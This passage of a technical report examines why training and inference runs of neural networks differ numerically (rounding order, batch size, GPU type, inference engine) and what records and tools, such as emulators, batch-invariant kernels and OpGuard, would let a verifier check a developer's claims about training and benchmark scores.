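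If the loss curves gently upwards, like the bottom of a bowl, the factor lies between 0 and 1 and the runs draw together. If it curves downwards, so that h is negative, the factor is greater than 1 and they move apart. They also move apart if the curve is so steep that each step overshoots. If the difference grows by a fraction g at every step, then after t steps it is

$$e_t = e(1+g)^t$$

Summers and Dinneen changed a weight of about 0.0067 by e = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If g = 0.01, the difference becomes as large as the weight itself when 1.01ᵗ reaches 1.3 × 10⁷, which takes ln(1.3 × 10⁷) / ln(1.01), or about 1,650 steps. Their batches held 512 pictures, so an epoch was 98 steps, and 1,650 steps is about 17 of the 500 epochs. The actual runs were far apart after three epochs. By the same calculation, g would have to be about 6 percent per step that early in training.

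A change of chip is worse than a single changed bit because it introduces a new difference at every step. If each step adds e in the same direction, which is the worst case, the total after t steps is

$$e\,\frac{(1+g)^t-1}{g}$$

With g = 0.01, this is about 170e after 100 steps and 2.1 million e after 1,000. A verifier who restarts from the prover's checkpoint every 100 steps therefore sees much smaller differences from an honest prover's results than one who replays 1,000 steps without restarting.

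The formula cannot hold for a whole run. If g is 1 percent, it predicts that after 500 epochs the changed weight will differ by a number with more than 200 digits. In practice, the growth levels off. In the ResNet-14 experiments, models that began one bit apart ended up disagreeing only as often as models with different initial weights.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) derived a formula in which a disturbance grows exponentially during training, then tested it. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with all randomness fixed, copied the network at a chosen step, disturbed one copy, and trained both on identical batches. The distance between their weights did not grow exponentially. It also followed nearly the same curve for large and small disturbances, although the formula makes the final distance proportional to e, the size of the disturbance. Rapid early growth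 that then levels off would fit both observations, but they leave the mechanism open.

They also found that g is far from constant. To test whether two trained networks had reached the same solution, they measured the loss along a straight line between their weights. A rise in loss along this line, called a barrier, means that the networks lie in separate valleys of the loss. Disturbing the weights by 0.01 percent of their initial size at the start of training produced a large barrier, but the same disturbance 0.5 percent of the way through training had much less effect.

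Summers and Dinneen had reported a seemingly opposite result to that of Kwok and colleagues. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before introducing any randomness, and the final accuracy varied nearly as much as when randomness was present from the start. But their randomness continued to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network only once, and the two teams measured different things. Using a different chip also disturbs training until the end, although much more gently than reshuffling the data does. A verifier should therefore not assume that replaying a late segment will be free of drift.

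### Language models

Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained a small language model seven more times to see whether some apparent improvements were only noise. One was a cap on the size of gradients, which had lowered the loss from 3.692 to 3.678. Changing the initial weights affected the results quite a lot, but randomness during training from the same initial weights had little effect. This disagrees with the image experiments, in which every source of randomness mattered about equally. Seven runs are too few to measure either effect precisely, so the disagreement may not be real.

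In Kwok and colleagues' image experiments, fine-tuning from already trained weights was generally stable. But in two language models, BERT and OLMo, more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning more sensitive to a disturbance. BERT's most heavily pre-trained checkpoint, at two million steps, had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. So a client who checks a fine-tuning service can't count on a well-trained base model to keep an honest replay close to the original run.

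### Reinforcement learning with two sets of software

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with an inference engine such as vLLM, then use a separate training program to recompute each answer's probability and adjust the weights. Both programs use the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The training program therefore adjusts the weights as if a slightly different model had written the answers.

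Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on eight A100 GPUs. They chose 1,460 maths questions that the model already solved 20 to 80 percent of the time, so a sound training method should approach a perfect score. When the training and inference programs both used BF16, the score with a standard algorithm peaked at 73 percent in one training framework and 84 percent in another, then fell. When both used FP16, which has three more mantissa bits, training was stable and the score reached about 99 percent. FP16 also made the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities for whole answers about 24 times smaller.

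The original model had scored about the same in every format, with 29.9 percent in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in FP32 on the AIME 2024 maths competition. A verifier could not have identified the developer's format from a benchmark score, yet the format largely determined whether further training would work.

Qi and colleagues call precision the root cause, but Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) give evidence in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* that agreement between the training program and the inference engine matters more. Compiling a model fuses several operations into one kernel, which can keep an intermediate value in FP32 where separate kernels would round it to BF16. Training was stable when both programs or neither were compiled, but collapsed when either one was compiled alone. When the training program was uncompiled, turning off compilation in the inference engine restored stability without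 increasing precision.

They then trained four models from the Qwen family, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on 8 to 32 GPUs. All four collapsed under the default settings but stayed stable when the training program kept FP32 intermediates only in the step that encodes word positions. This change reduced the average mismatch by only 3 to 22 percent in the three models where they measured it, so the average size of a numerical difference is evidently a poor guide to the harm it does. The experiments cover one family of models and two sets of maths problems, and other models may be sensitive in different parts.

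Rounding can also delay updates to the copy of the model that generates the answers. The training program keeps its master weights in FP32 and sends the inference engine a BF16 copy. Near 0.02, BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a master weight that starts at one of these values must move about 0.00006 before the copy changes. At a common learning rate, each step moves the weight by about 0.000001, so the copy changes only after about 60 steps in the same direction. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, fewer than 1 in 200 of the copied weights changed at each step, and the copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master.

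The BF16 copy and the FP32 master can score very differently. In one run, the copy scored 59.8 percent on a programming test and the master scored 9.1 percent. The gap reached at least 12 points at some checkpoint in five of the nine runs Gao and Gao checked, and it was that large at the end of two. A developer's claim about a score can therefore be true of the BF16 copy and false of the saved FP32 file. Gao and Gao propose rounding each weight up or down at random, with odds that make the copy match the master on average, and computing the training loss on that copy. This kept the two versions within 3 points of each other in 12 runs, but a verifier would have to reproduce a random choice for every weight at every step. Gao and Gao tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, often with a single seed.

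In reinforcement learning, even an honest re-run may not reach a similar score. If a prover trained with a matched pair of programs and a verifier repeats the run with a mixed pair, the verifier's model could collapse although nobody lied. The transcript therefore needs to name both programs and their compilation settings. It should also include the answers the model wrote, so that a verifier can check the weight updates without generating the text again.

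### What weights, predictions and scores can reveal

An exact comparison of weights will flag even honest developers after a full re-run with nondeterministic kernels or on another type of chip. The distance between the weights alone gives a verifier little idea whether two models have reached the same solution. In Kwok and colleagues' image experiments, models with weights further apart had higher barriers between them, but the researchers found little or no such relationship in fine-tuned language models.

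Comparing individual predictions reveals more about behaviour, but a full re-run still cannot confirm much about how the model was made. If a developer lies about the random seed for ResNet-14's initial weights, the verifier's model will disagree with the developer's on about 10.7 percent of pictures. If the developer told the truth and a single bit differed, the models would disagree on about 10.6 percent, so no threshold could separate the two cases. The verifier would need to compare the runs over a short segment, while the difference expected from a truthful claim is still small.

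Average accuracy hides these disagreements because they largely cancel. Two models that each get 1,000 of 10,000 pictures wrong can disagree on as many as 2,000 and still have the same accuracy. For ResNet-14, the standard deviation of 0.21 points for one run implies about 0.30 points for the difference between two runs. A verifier who accepts differences of up to two standard deviations would allow 0.6 points, or a net 60 pictures, even if all 60 came from one class.

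Breaking the score down by group helps, but group scores also vary more between honest runs than the overall score does. Zhuang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a single class varied up to 4 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Part of this is due to small samples. Even if every picture were equally unstable, accuracy would vary about 3.2 times as much for a class with a tenth of the pictures, and 10 times as much for a class with a hundredth.

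Results varied most for the groups with the fewest examples in the training data. In a set of celebrity photographs, only 0.8 percent of the training images showed men with the attribute the model had to detect. The rate at which the model missed that attribute in men varied 4.6 times as much between runs as the overall rate. To test results for such a group, a verifier first has to know how much they vary between honest runs, and ten training runs are enough to estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value.

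## Experiments that repeat inference and evaluation

Inference means running a model to produce text. A verifier has to repeat inference to check a claimed test score, and reinforcement learning uses it to generate the answers that the model learns from. Inference is easier to repeat than training because the weights stay fixed and answering one question takes seconds or minutes. Researchers have therefore traced its rounding differences in much more detail.

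### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. At that point, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

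Thinking Machines attribute differences between repeated inference runs to the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together, in batches of varying size. With a large batch, each core of the GPU can compute complete sums for its own part of the output. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial sums at the end. This changes the reduction order, so a user's result depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines argue that a common earlier explanation, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for inference because a typical forward pass contains no atomic additions.

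Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, and that the bits change because the software picks a different kernel or setting for a different batch. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) supports this with a test in which runs with 8 and 256 simultaneous sequences used the same stored kernel choices, and 99.3 percent of their token log-probabilities agreed.

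A rounding difference changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. In one run, the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, it assigned "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. After the first different token, the two runs are continuing different texts, so their outputs can become very different.

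*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* turns this into a rough prediction. Let the margin be the difference between the natural logarithms of the top two probabilities. In three small models, the chance that a margin was below a small value x was about 0.06x to 0.17x. In BF16, changing the type of GPU typically shifted the margin by 0.063. Taking 0.1x as a middle value, and counting only the half of shifts that favour the second token, the chance of a flip at each token is about ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.3 percent. The chance that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is

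$$1-(1-p)^L$$

where p is the chance per token. For 1,000 tokens this gives 96 percent. In FP32 the typical shift was only 0.00002 to 0.00004, which gives 0.1 to 0.2 percent. More precision makes flips rarer in proportion, but they never stop entirely unless the arithmetic is identical.

### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation in the forward pass that add up many numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. The new kernels for the first two add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Attention was harder because the server may process the earlier tokens all at once or in several parts. Thinking Machines fixed the size of each piece of the sum instead of the number of pieces, so 1,000 tokens always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new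 kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Matrix multiplication became about 20 percent slower. In one test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

The inference engines vLLM and SGLang have since added similar modes, and the measured slowdowns vary widely. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* reports that vLLM's mode reduced throughput to 0.55 times normal with 32 simultaneous requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a scenario in which a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, though the worst cases came from overloaded servers.

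Most of this slowdown seems avoidable. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels, fixes the shape of the batch, and adds only 5.4 to 6.9 percent to the running time. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant inference. Xin and colleagues fix the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel, then tune those values for the expected traffic. Their system took 4 to 17 percent more time per token than normal. But its outputs match only within one deployment, so a verifier would need the same GPUs, division of work between them, and tuned values.

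Batch-invariant kernels also help with a mismatch in reinforcement learning, where the program that writes answers and the program that trains on them can compute different probabilities for the same tokens. When Xin and colleagues ran both programs on the same kernels, the probabilities matched bit for bit on every token. They then repeated the BF16 maths experiment in which Qi, Liu and colleagues had seen training collapse. The average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard software but reached 0.843 with matched kernels. These are single runs, but they support Ke, Cai and Wang's view that agreement between the two programs matters more than numerical precision.

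### How hardware moves benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy across the set-ups on two sets of maths problems.

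| Model | AIME 2024: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

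The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as a variation of up to 9 percent. That figure is a standard deviation over twelve results, so the best and worst set-ups must have been at least 17 points apart. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. The standard deviation would be about the same if a coin toss decided whether each answer was right.

For the same model and test, answer length also varied across set-ups, with a standard deviation that averaged about 9,200 tokens per problem in BF16. The two ordinary models' answers varied by only about 120 to 210 tokens, partly because Yuan and colleagues capped them at 2,048 tokens and the reasoning models' answers at 32,768.

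FP32 removed nearly all of the variation but doubled memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each multiplication. LayerCast used 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged. The researchers did not test models above 70 billion parameters or accelerators from other manufacturers.

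*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* extends the comparison to the H100. With ordinary BF16 software, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model and test. The paper's system, ReproFuse, uses ordinary FP32 instructions instead of tensor cores, because the IEEE standard specifies their results exactly. The outputs of the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, were identical on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. The attention kernels still gave different results on the H100, and this changed one of 381,426 tokens in one test.

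Other differences between set-ups can look like hardware effects. One of the models in the same study automatically received the current date in its prompt, so test runs on either side of midnight differed on up to 37.6 percent of problems. *Dating the Model* (2026) compares such effects for one model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78 percent of the average when the date varied, 0.61 percent when batch size varied, 0.52 percent when number format varied and 0.48 percent when GPU type varied.

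The choice of inference engine can matter much more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on the same H100 with six engines. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, one model scored 78.5 percent with the reference engine and 61.9 percent with Ollama. Much of the gap came from hidden defaults in Ollama, which added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words. Correcting these settings one at a time raised the score by 7.4 and 11.7 points. After corrections like these, purely numerical choices could still move scores by up to 3.5 points on a science test with 198 questions. The success rate of prompts designed to defeat one model's safety training also varied by 8.9 points between engines. An auditor who repeats a safety test with another engine could easily mistake such a difference for evidence that the original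 claim was false.

### How large a difference in scores has to be

As with the image classifiers, the overall score may barely change even when many answers do. Xin and colleagues ran GSM8K at three levels of server load. For one model, the text changed on 790 of the 1,319 problems and the final answer changed on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports the same pattern in diffusion language models, which fill in text in parallel instead of word by word.

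Suppose a verifier repeats a test on the same weights and the same questions. If a fraction d of N answers switch between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{d/N}$$

For the 33 changed answers on GSM8K, the standard deviation of the difference between two scores is at most 0.44 points, so a verifier who allows two standard deviations should accept differences of up to about 0.9 points. If the verifier instead knows the standard deviation s of a single score, the limit is 2√2 × s, or about 2.8s.

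Agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, vary more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each set-up ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the scores was between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Some of this variation may come from the tools and their timing rather than from rounding.

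| Test | Standard deviation of one score (points) | Difference that two single runs should exceed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one model at three loads (Xin and colleagues) | about 0.3 | 0.9 |
| MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 (Yuan and colleagues) | 1.04 | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, temperature zero (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 1.0 to 1.8 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 (Yuan and colleagues) | 9.15 | 26 |

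These limits are approximate, and other models may vary by different amounts on the same test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), for instance, reports that one model with an unchanged prompt scored between 61.0 and 64.3 percent on GSM8K problems, and that up to 9.8 percent of items switched between runs.

Averaging several runs makes smaller differences detectable. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two single runs must differ by 4.2 points, but two averages of ten runs need to differ by only 1.3. The verifier should also ask how many runs the developer made. A developer who runs the test ten times and publishes only the best score gains about 2.3 points on average, and the verifier cannot detect this with one re-run.

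Comparing two models adds another source of uncertainty, because a different set of questions might have favoured the other model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that when both models answer the same questions, the effect of question choice is typically smaller than the variation between repeated answers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. In its experiments, scores moved by up to 6 points because of the memory and processing power available to the agent, not because of rounding.

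### Replaying inference bit for bit

A verifier can avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing the model's internal numbers instead of its scores. Cankaya ran vLLM and another common program, Hugging Face Transformers, on rented NVIDIA GPUs without deterministic settings. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. When comparing different setups, Cankaya forced every run to process the same tokens so that one flipped token could not invalidate the comparison.

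Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the GPU model, the software, the number format and its kernel, and the number of GPUs each matrix was split across stayed the same. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The A40 did not match the A100, although NVIDIA sells both as Ampere chips. The A40's internal values differed from the A100's nearly as much as the H100's did, so a record needs to name more than the chip generation.

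Moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 did not change the results. Neither did placing successive layers on different GPUs, because this only passes values from one GPU to the next. Changing the batch size usually altered the results, but neighbouring sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave bit-for-bit identical ones. When the model was reading a prompt (prefill), batch size had no effect above about 4,000 tokens. When it was writing an answer token by token (decode), identical results across batch sizes became rarer as sequences grew longer. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the results.

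The only true randomness came from some models with INT-quantised weights, which software stores as small integers and converts back during the calculation. Qwen3-8B in one such format, GPTQ, gave identical results across repeated runs with Marlin, vLLM's usual kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM used a kernel that contains atomic additions, and repeated runs differed. Another integer format, AWQ, was deterministic. A verifier therefore cannot determine from the format alone whether exact replay is possible.

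Cankaya also tested what a verifier can detect by replaying A100 results on an H100, or the reverse, without correcting for the different chip. A false statement about the attention algorithm produced a discrepancy 5 to 10 times as large as the ordinary difference between the chips' results, and a false statement about the integer format produced one 21 to 27 times as large. False statements about batch size or the number of GPUs sharing each matrix were undetectable. This gap is serious because a prover could hide extra work by adding unreported requests to a batch.

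### The emulator and the five records

To close this gap, Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors. It models the tensor cores and special function units, and reproduces the reduction order of each kernel and which operations the compiler fuses. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library selects from many kernels according to the shape of the matrices, so Cankaya catalogued its selections for each type of GPU. The catalogued kernels use only four reduction structures.

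The emulator reproduced the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-4B, which process each token separately, bit for bit on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For an attention block on the A100 with 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. It also matched a complete pass through the model's 36 layers, but the published results cover only an A100 and sequences of 32 and 250 tokens. It failed in one case, on an H100 with 100 tokens, where cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that the emulator did not model and 37.9 percent of the values from one matrix multiplication differed.

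For inference without atomic additions, Cankaya concludes that a prover needs to record five things:

1. The exact model of GPU.
2. The exact weights, in the number format used to run the model.
3. How the work was divided between GPUs, separately for prefill and decode.
4. All software versions and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each forward pass.

If the server mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the record also needs the status and length of each sequence. Xin and colleagues' results suggest that the record should include how much of each prompt's computation the server reused from its cache, because this can change how attention groups its sums. To repeat the choice of tokens at temperatures above zero, a verifier would also need the sampling settings and random seed.

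The verifier need not check everything. If a fraction p of records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Cankaya considers a check of 50 batches of 64 sequences each. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 independent checks give a 96 percent chance of detection. But if the prover falsifies whole batches, there are only 50 independent checks, and the chance falls to about 5 percent. A verifier should therefore draw single sequences from many different batches, though reproducing each one still requires the shape of its batch.

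Cankaya estimates that this sample would need about three large server processors running for a day, or at least ten times as many to allow for the overhead of emulation. The estimate looks optimistic, because it assumes a rate per processor about 500 times higher than the Hawkeye emulator's, which performed about 3 billion operations per second on a single, much smaller processor. It therefore depends on much faster code as well as larger machines.

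The emulator also covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their blocks. Cankaya found that several such models gave repeatable results on real GPUs, and argued from the code of one that emulating it would require no new kind of arithmetic. Nobody has yet tested this. The emulator does not cover AMD GPUs or other accelerators, and Cankaya did not test the backward pass of training.

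### Why these results do not carry over directly to training

In inference, each request has its own correct answer, which the other requests should not affect. Xin and colleagues state this as an assumption behind their guarantee, but it does not hold for gradients. The gradient of a weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so adding an example should change the result. A kernel that gives each request the same bits in the forward pass, whatever else is in the batch, does not determine how to add up the requests' gradients.

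Atomic additions are also more common in the backward pass. Thinking Machines says the backward pass of FlashAttention is the one common operation in language models that is inefficient without atomics. A widely used version that avoids them does 40 percent more arithmetic. Cankaya adds that some normalization kernels use atomics to compute weight gradients. Deterministic alternatives exist, but a verifier cannot assume that a developer used them.

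Communication between chips also matters more in training. Many models can answer prompts on one GPU or a few, while a large training run adds gradients across hundreds or thousands. The order of that addition depends on the number of GPUs, the connections between them and the method the communication software uses. Xin and colleagues found that even in inference, the software may switch methods depending on how much data it sends. A training transcript therefore needs a more detailed account of communication than Cankaya's five records provide.

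Finally, errors in training carry over from one step to the next. In inference the weights do not change, so a rounding difference in one request cannot affect a later, unrelated one. Within an answer, the verifier can supply the prover's recorded tokens, which keeps one changed token from altering the rest of the answer. The recorded text therefore works as a checkpoint after every token. The equivalent in training would be to save all the weights and the optimizer's state after every step. For a large model this can take terabytes per step, so developers save checkpoints much less often, and rounding differences can grow between checkpoints.

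## Records from production systems

Some AI companies regularly repeat parts of their training runs and compare the results bit by bit to find bugs and broken chips. When a run on thousands of GPUs goes wrong, engineers restart it from a checkpoint and look for the first number that differs from a good run. This works only if two healthy runs produce the same bits.

A wrong diagnosis can waste days of computing, so these companies have good reason to make the comparison reliable. Their reports are the best evidence that exact replay is possible at full scale. But in every case one organisation controls both runs, has all the code and records, and has no reason to deceive itself. It also chooses which results to publish. The three most detailed papers all come from teams at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, so they do not confirm one another independently.

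An early example of reproducible training is PaLM, Google's 2022 language model with up to 540 billion parameters. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's engineers had to constrain the entire hardware and software stack so that a restart from any checkpoint would give bit-identical results.

ByteDance now keeps deterministic settings on during production training, so that a replay uses the same kernels and reduction order as the original run. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that this changes the time per step by less than 0.01 percent. Zhuang and colleagues had measured slowdowns of 1 to 646 percent on older GPUs. ByteDance rewrote the kernels that caused trouble, which may explain much of the gap, but *SDCs in the Wild* doesn't break down its figure by model or chip.

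### Deterministic kernels in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels whose outputs match bit for bit across pre-training, post-training and inference. Most of the nondeterminism that DeepSeek had to remove was in the backward pass, which the inference experiments did not cover.

In the backward pass of attention, many of a GPU's compute units contribute to the gradient for the same earlier token. Conventional kernels combine these contributions with atomic additions. DeepSeek gives each compute unit its own buffer, then adds up the buffers in a fixed order.

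Mixture-of-experts layers have a similar problem between GPUs. Several GPUs send data to one buffer on a receiving GPU, and each item's position depends on the order in which the items arrive. DeepSeek works out the order of the tokens in advance and gives each sender a separate part of the buffer. For one unusually narrow matrix multiplication, DeepSeek still splits each sum among compute units to save time, but a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order.

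DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS library with its own, DeepGEMM, throughout. This could help a verifier because DeepGEMM's code is public, whereas Cankaya had to catalogue by experiment which kernel cuBLAS chooses for each matrix shape. However, the training system rounds some gradients up or down at random before GPUs exchange them, so an exact replay would also need the state of that random-number generator.

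The report gives no figure for the overhead. It calls it "minimal" overall and says that the new matrix kernels match or beat the usual ones in "most major scenarios", so they may be slower in others. DeepSeek says the purposes are debugging, analysing stability and keeping later training consistent. A company would probably not accept a large slowdown for those purposes, but an outsider cannot work out a percentage from this.

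### How OpGuard compares two runs

OpGuard, which Zhou and colleagues built at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares a suspect training run with a reference run. The reference may be an older version of the software, the same software with one setting changed, or simply a repeat. The comparison has three stages:

1. OpGuard runs both programs for a few steps to find the operations that they share, such as linear layers, normalization and attention blocks. Two programs may use different kernels inside these operations, but the arrays of numbers that pass between them should be the same.
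2. It then runs the training with a small extra kernel before and after each of these operations. The extra kernel reduces the whole array to a 32-bit fingerprint.
3. Finally, it lines up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for small differences in order, and finds the longest stretch from the start in which every pair matches. A full comparison of the arrays confirms the first mismatch, and engineers begin their search there.

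The fingerprint is the XOR of all the four-byte words in the array. Each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of words have a 1 in that position. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, and a random corruption has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving it unchanged. But swapping two rows, or flipping the same bit in two words, never changes it. This is acceptable for debugging, but a dishonest prover could alter any number of weights and then adjust one more word to restore the original fingerprint. A verifier would need a cryptographic hash, and Zhou and colleagues avoided stronger hashes because they take more computation.

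OpGuard does not try to make every run deterministic. It fixes the sources of variation that do not reflect on the program's correctness and leaves the rest visible:

| Source of variation | What OpGuard does | What a remaining difference usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers and data order | fixes all seeds and the order of batches | different data or settings |
| Library kernels | turns on deterministic modes, turns off automatic kernel selection and TF32 | different software versions, or a library bug |
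| Sums across GPUs | fixes the communication method and the layout of connections | a hardware fault |
| Custom kernels and thread timing | leaves them alone | a bug in the kernel |

Splitting a matrix across several GPUs also changes the reduction order. To compare runs with different splits, OpGuard can make every GPU run the unsplit calculation. This helps a company that can rerun both versions, but it would not help a verifier who has only the record of an ordinary split run, because the unsplit calculation rounds differently from the recorded one.

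### A bug after 3,000 steps

ByteDance was training a model that handles both images and text on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert warned of unusual gradient sizes. Expert developers spent five days repeating experiments, changing settings and swapping kernels without making progress.

The cause was a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of parallel threads. It was in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each token. Rare patterns of tokens triggered it, and it corrupted a few rows on one GPU. The next forward pass read those rows and spread the error to other GPUs. The loss was still identical to a correct run's at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081.

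Zhou and colleagues give a diagnosis time of 15 minutes with OpGuard. This is an engineer's estimate of the time needed to inspect and confirm the result. It excludes replaying the run, so the comparison with five days somewhat overstates the time saved.

The faulty kernel had been in PyTorch for seven years and was still in active use. An honest developer using standard software could therefore record a training step that a verifier cannot reproduce, even on the same type of GPU.

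### What OpGuard found, and what it cost

The paper describes 20 failures from ByteDance's production systems and 10 from public software projects. OpGuard found the first faulty operation in all 20 production cases and in 8 of the 10 public ones. Engineers had passed the production cases to OpGuard after simpler methods failed, so these cases do not show how often training runs go wrong.

Nine of the 20 production faults could make the same program give different results on the same type of machine: five race conditions, two nondeterministic kernels and two faulty chips. In 13 of the 20 cases, the mismatch appeared in the first step. In three, it appeared only after more than 3,000 steps, but engineers usually replay from a shared checkpoint, so these step numbers do not prove that thousands of consecutive steps had matched.

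Zhou and colleagues report no false alarms once engineers had adapted OpGuard to a model. This claim is weaker for a verifier, because some of the "bugs" were legitimate differences in rounding. In one case, two versions of a program converted numbers to BF16 at different points. In another, two versions of the optimizer added numbers differently, and in a third, a different network layout changed the reduction order across GPUs. A company may well want to remove such differences, but they would not show that a developer had lied.

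Adapting OpGuard to a new model also meant writing a rule to ignore each of 2 to 10 harmless mismatches, such as those in unused padding. Engineers who trust the code's owner can do this in a few minutes. A verifier checking a rival would have to make sure the rival could not hide anything in the ignored arrays.

In the same evaluation, TTrace, a tool that accepts small numerical differences, flagged only 11 of the 20 production faults, even after Zhou and colleagues adapted it to these cases. It missed several faults in which only a few numbers in a gradient were wrong, because the errors were smaller than its tolerances.

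Fingerprinting every operation made training take 78 to 94 percent longer. Engineers normally use a lighter mode that skips the most trusted operations and adds 25 to 44 percent to training time. A third mode checks only some of the data that GPUs send one another, adds at most 1 percent, and can run throughout a production job. A prover could probably record the third kind of fingerprint for a whole training run, but the more detailed kinds would be practical only for selected segments.

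### Runs on different kinds of accelerator

The OpGuard paper's introduction says that the tool supports different hardware, including GPUs and NPUs (accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend). The evaluation does not show that a run on one kind of chip matched a run on another, and none of the 30 documented cases compares two chip types. According to the appendices, the tracing tools for NPUs are still in development, and cuBLAS gives reproducible results only on GPUs with the same architecture and number of compute units. The evidence shows at most that engineers can use OpGuard on several kinds of hardware to compare runs on matching hardware.

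The bench tests suggest why runs on different chip types would be unlikely to match. An A100 and an H100 group products differently when adding them, so two honest runs, one on each chip, would probably stop matching at one of the first matrix multiplications. OpGuard could still show that the data and starting weights were the same up to that point, but it could not distinguish later rounding differences from cheating.

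*DeepSeek-V4* also describes tests on both NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. It reports that DeepSeek's method for overlapping communication and calculation ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives on general inference workloads. These speed measurements do not show that the two chips gave the same numbers.

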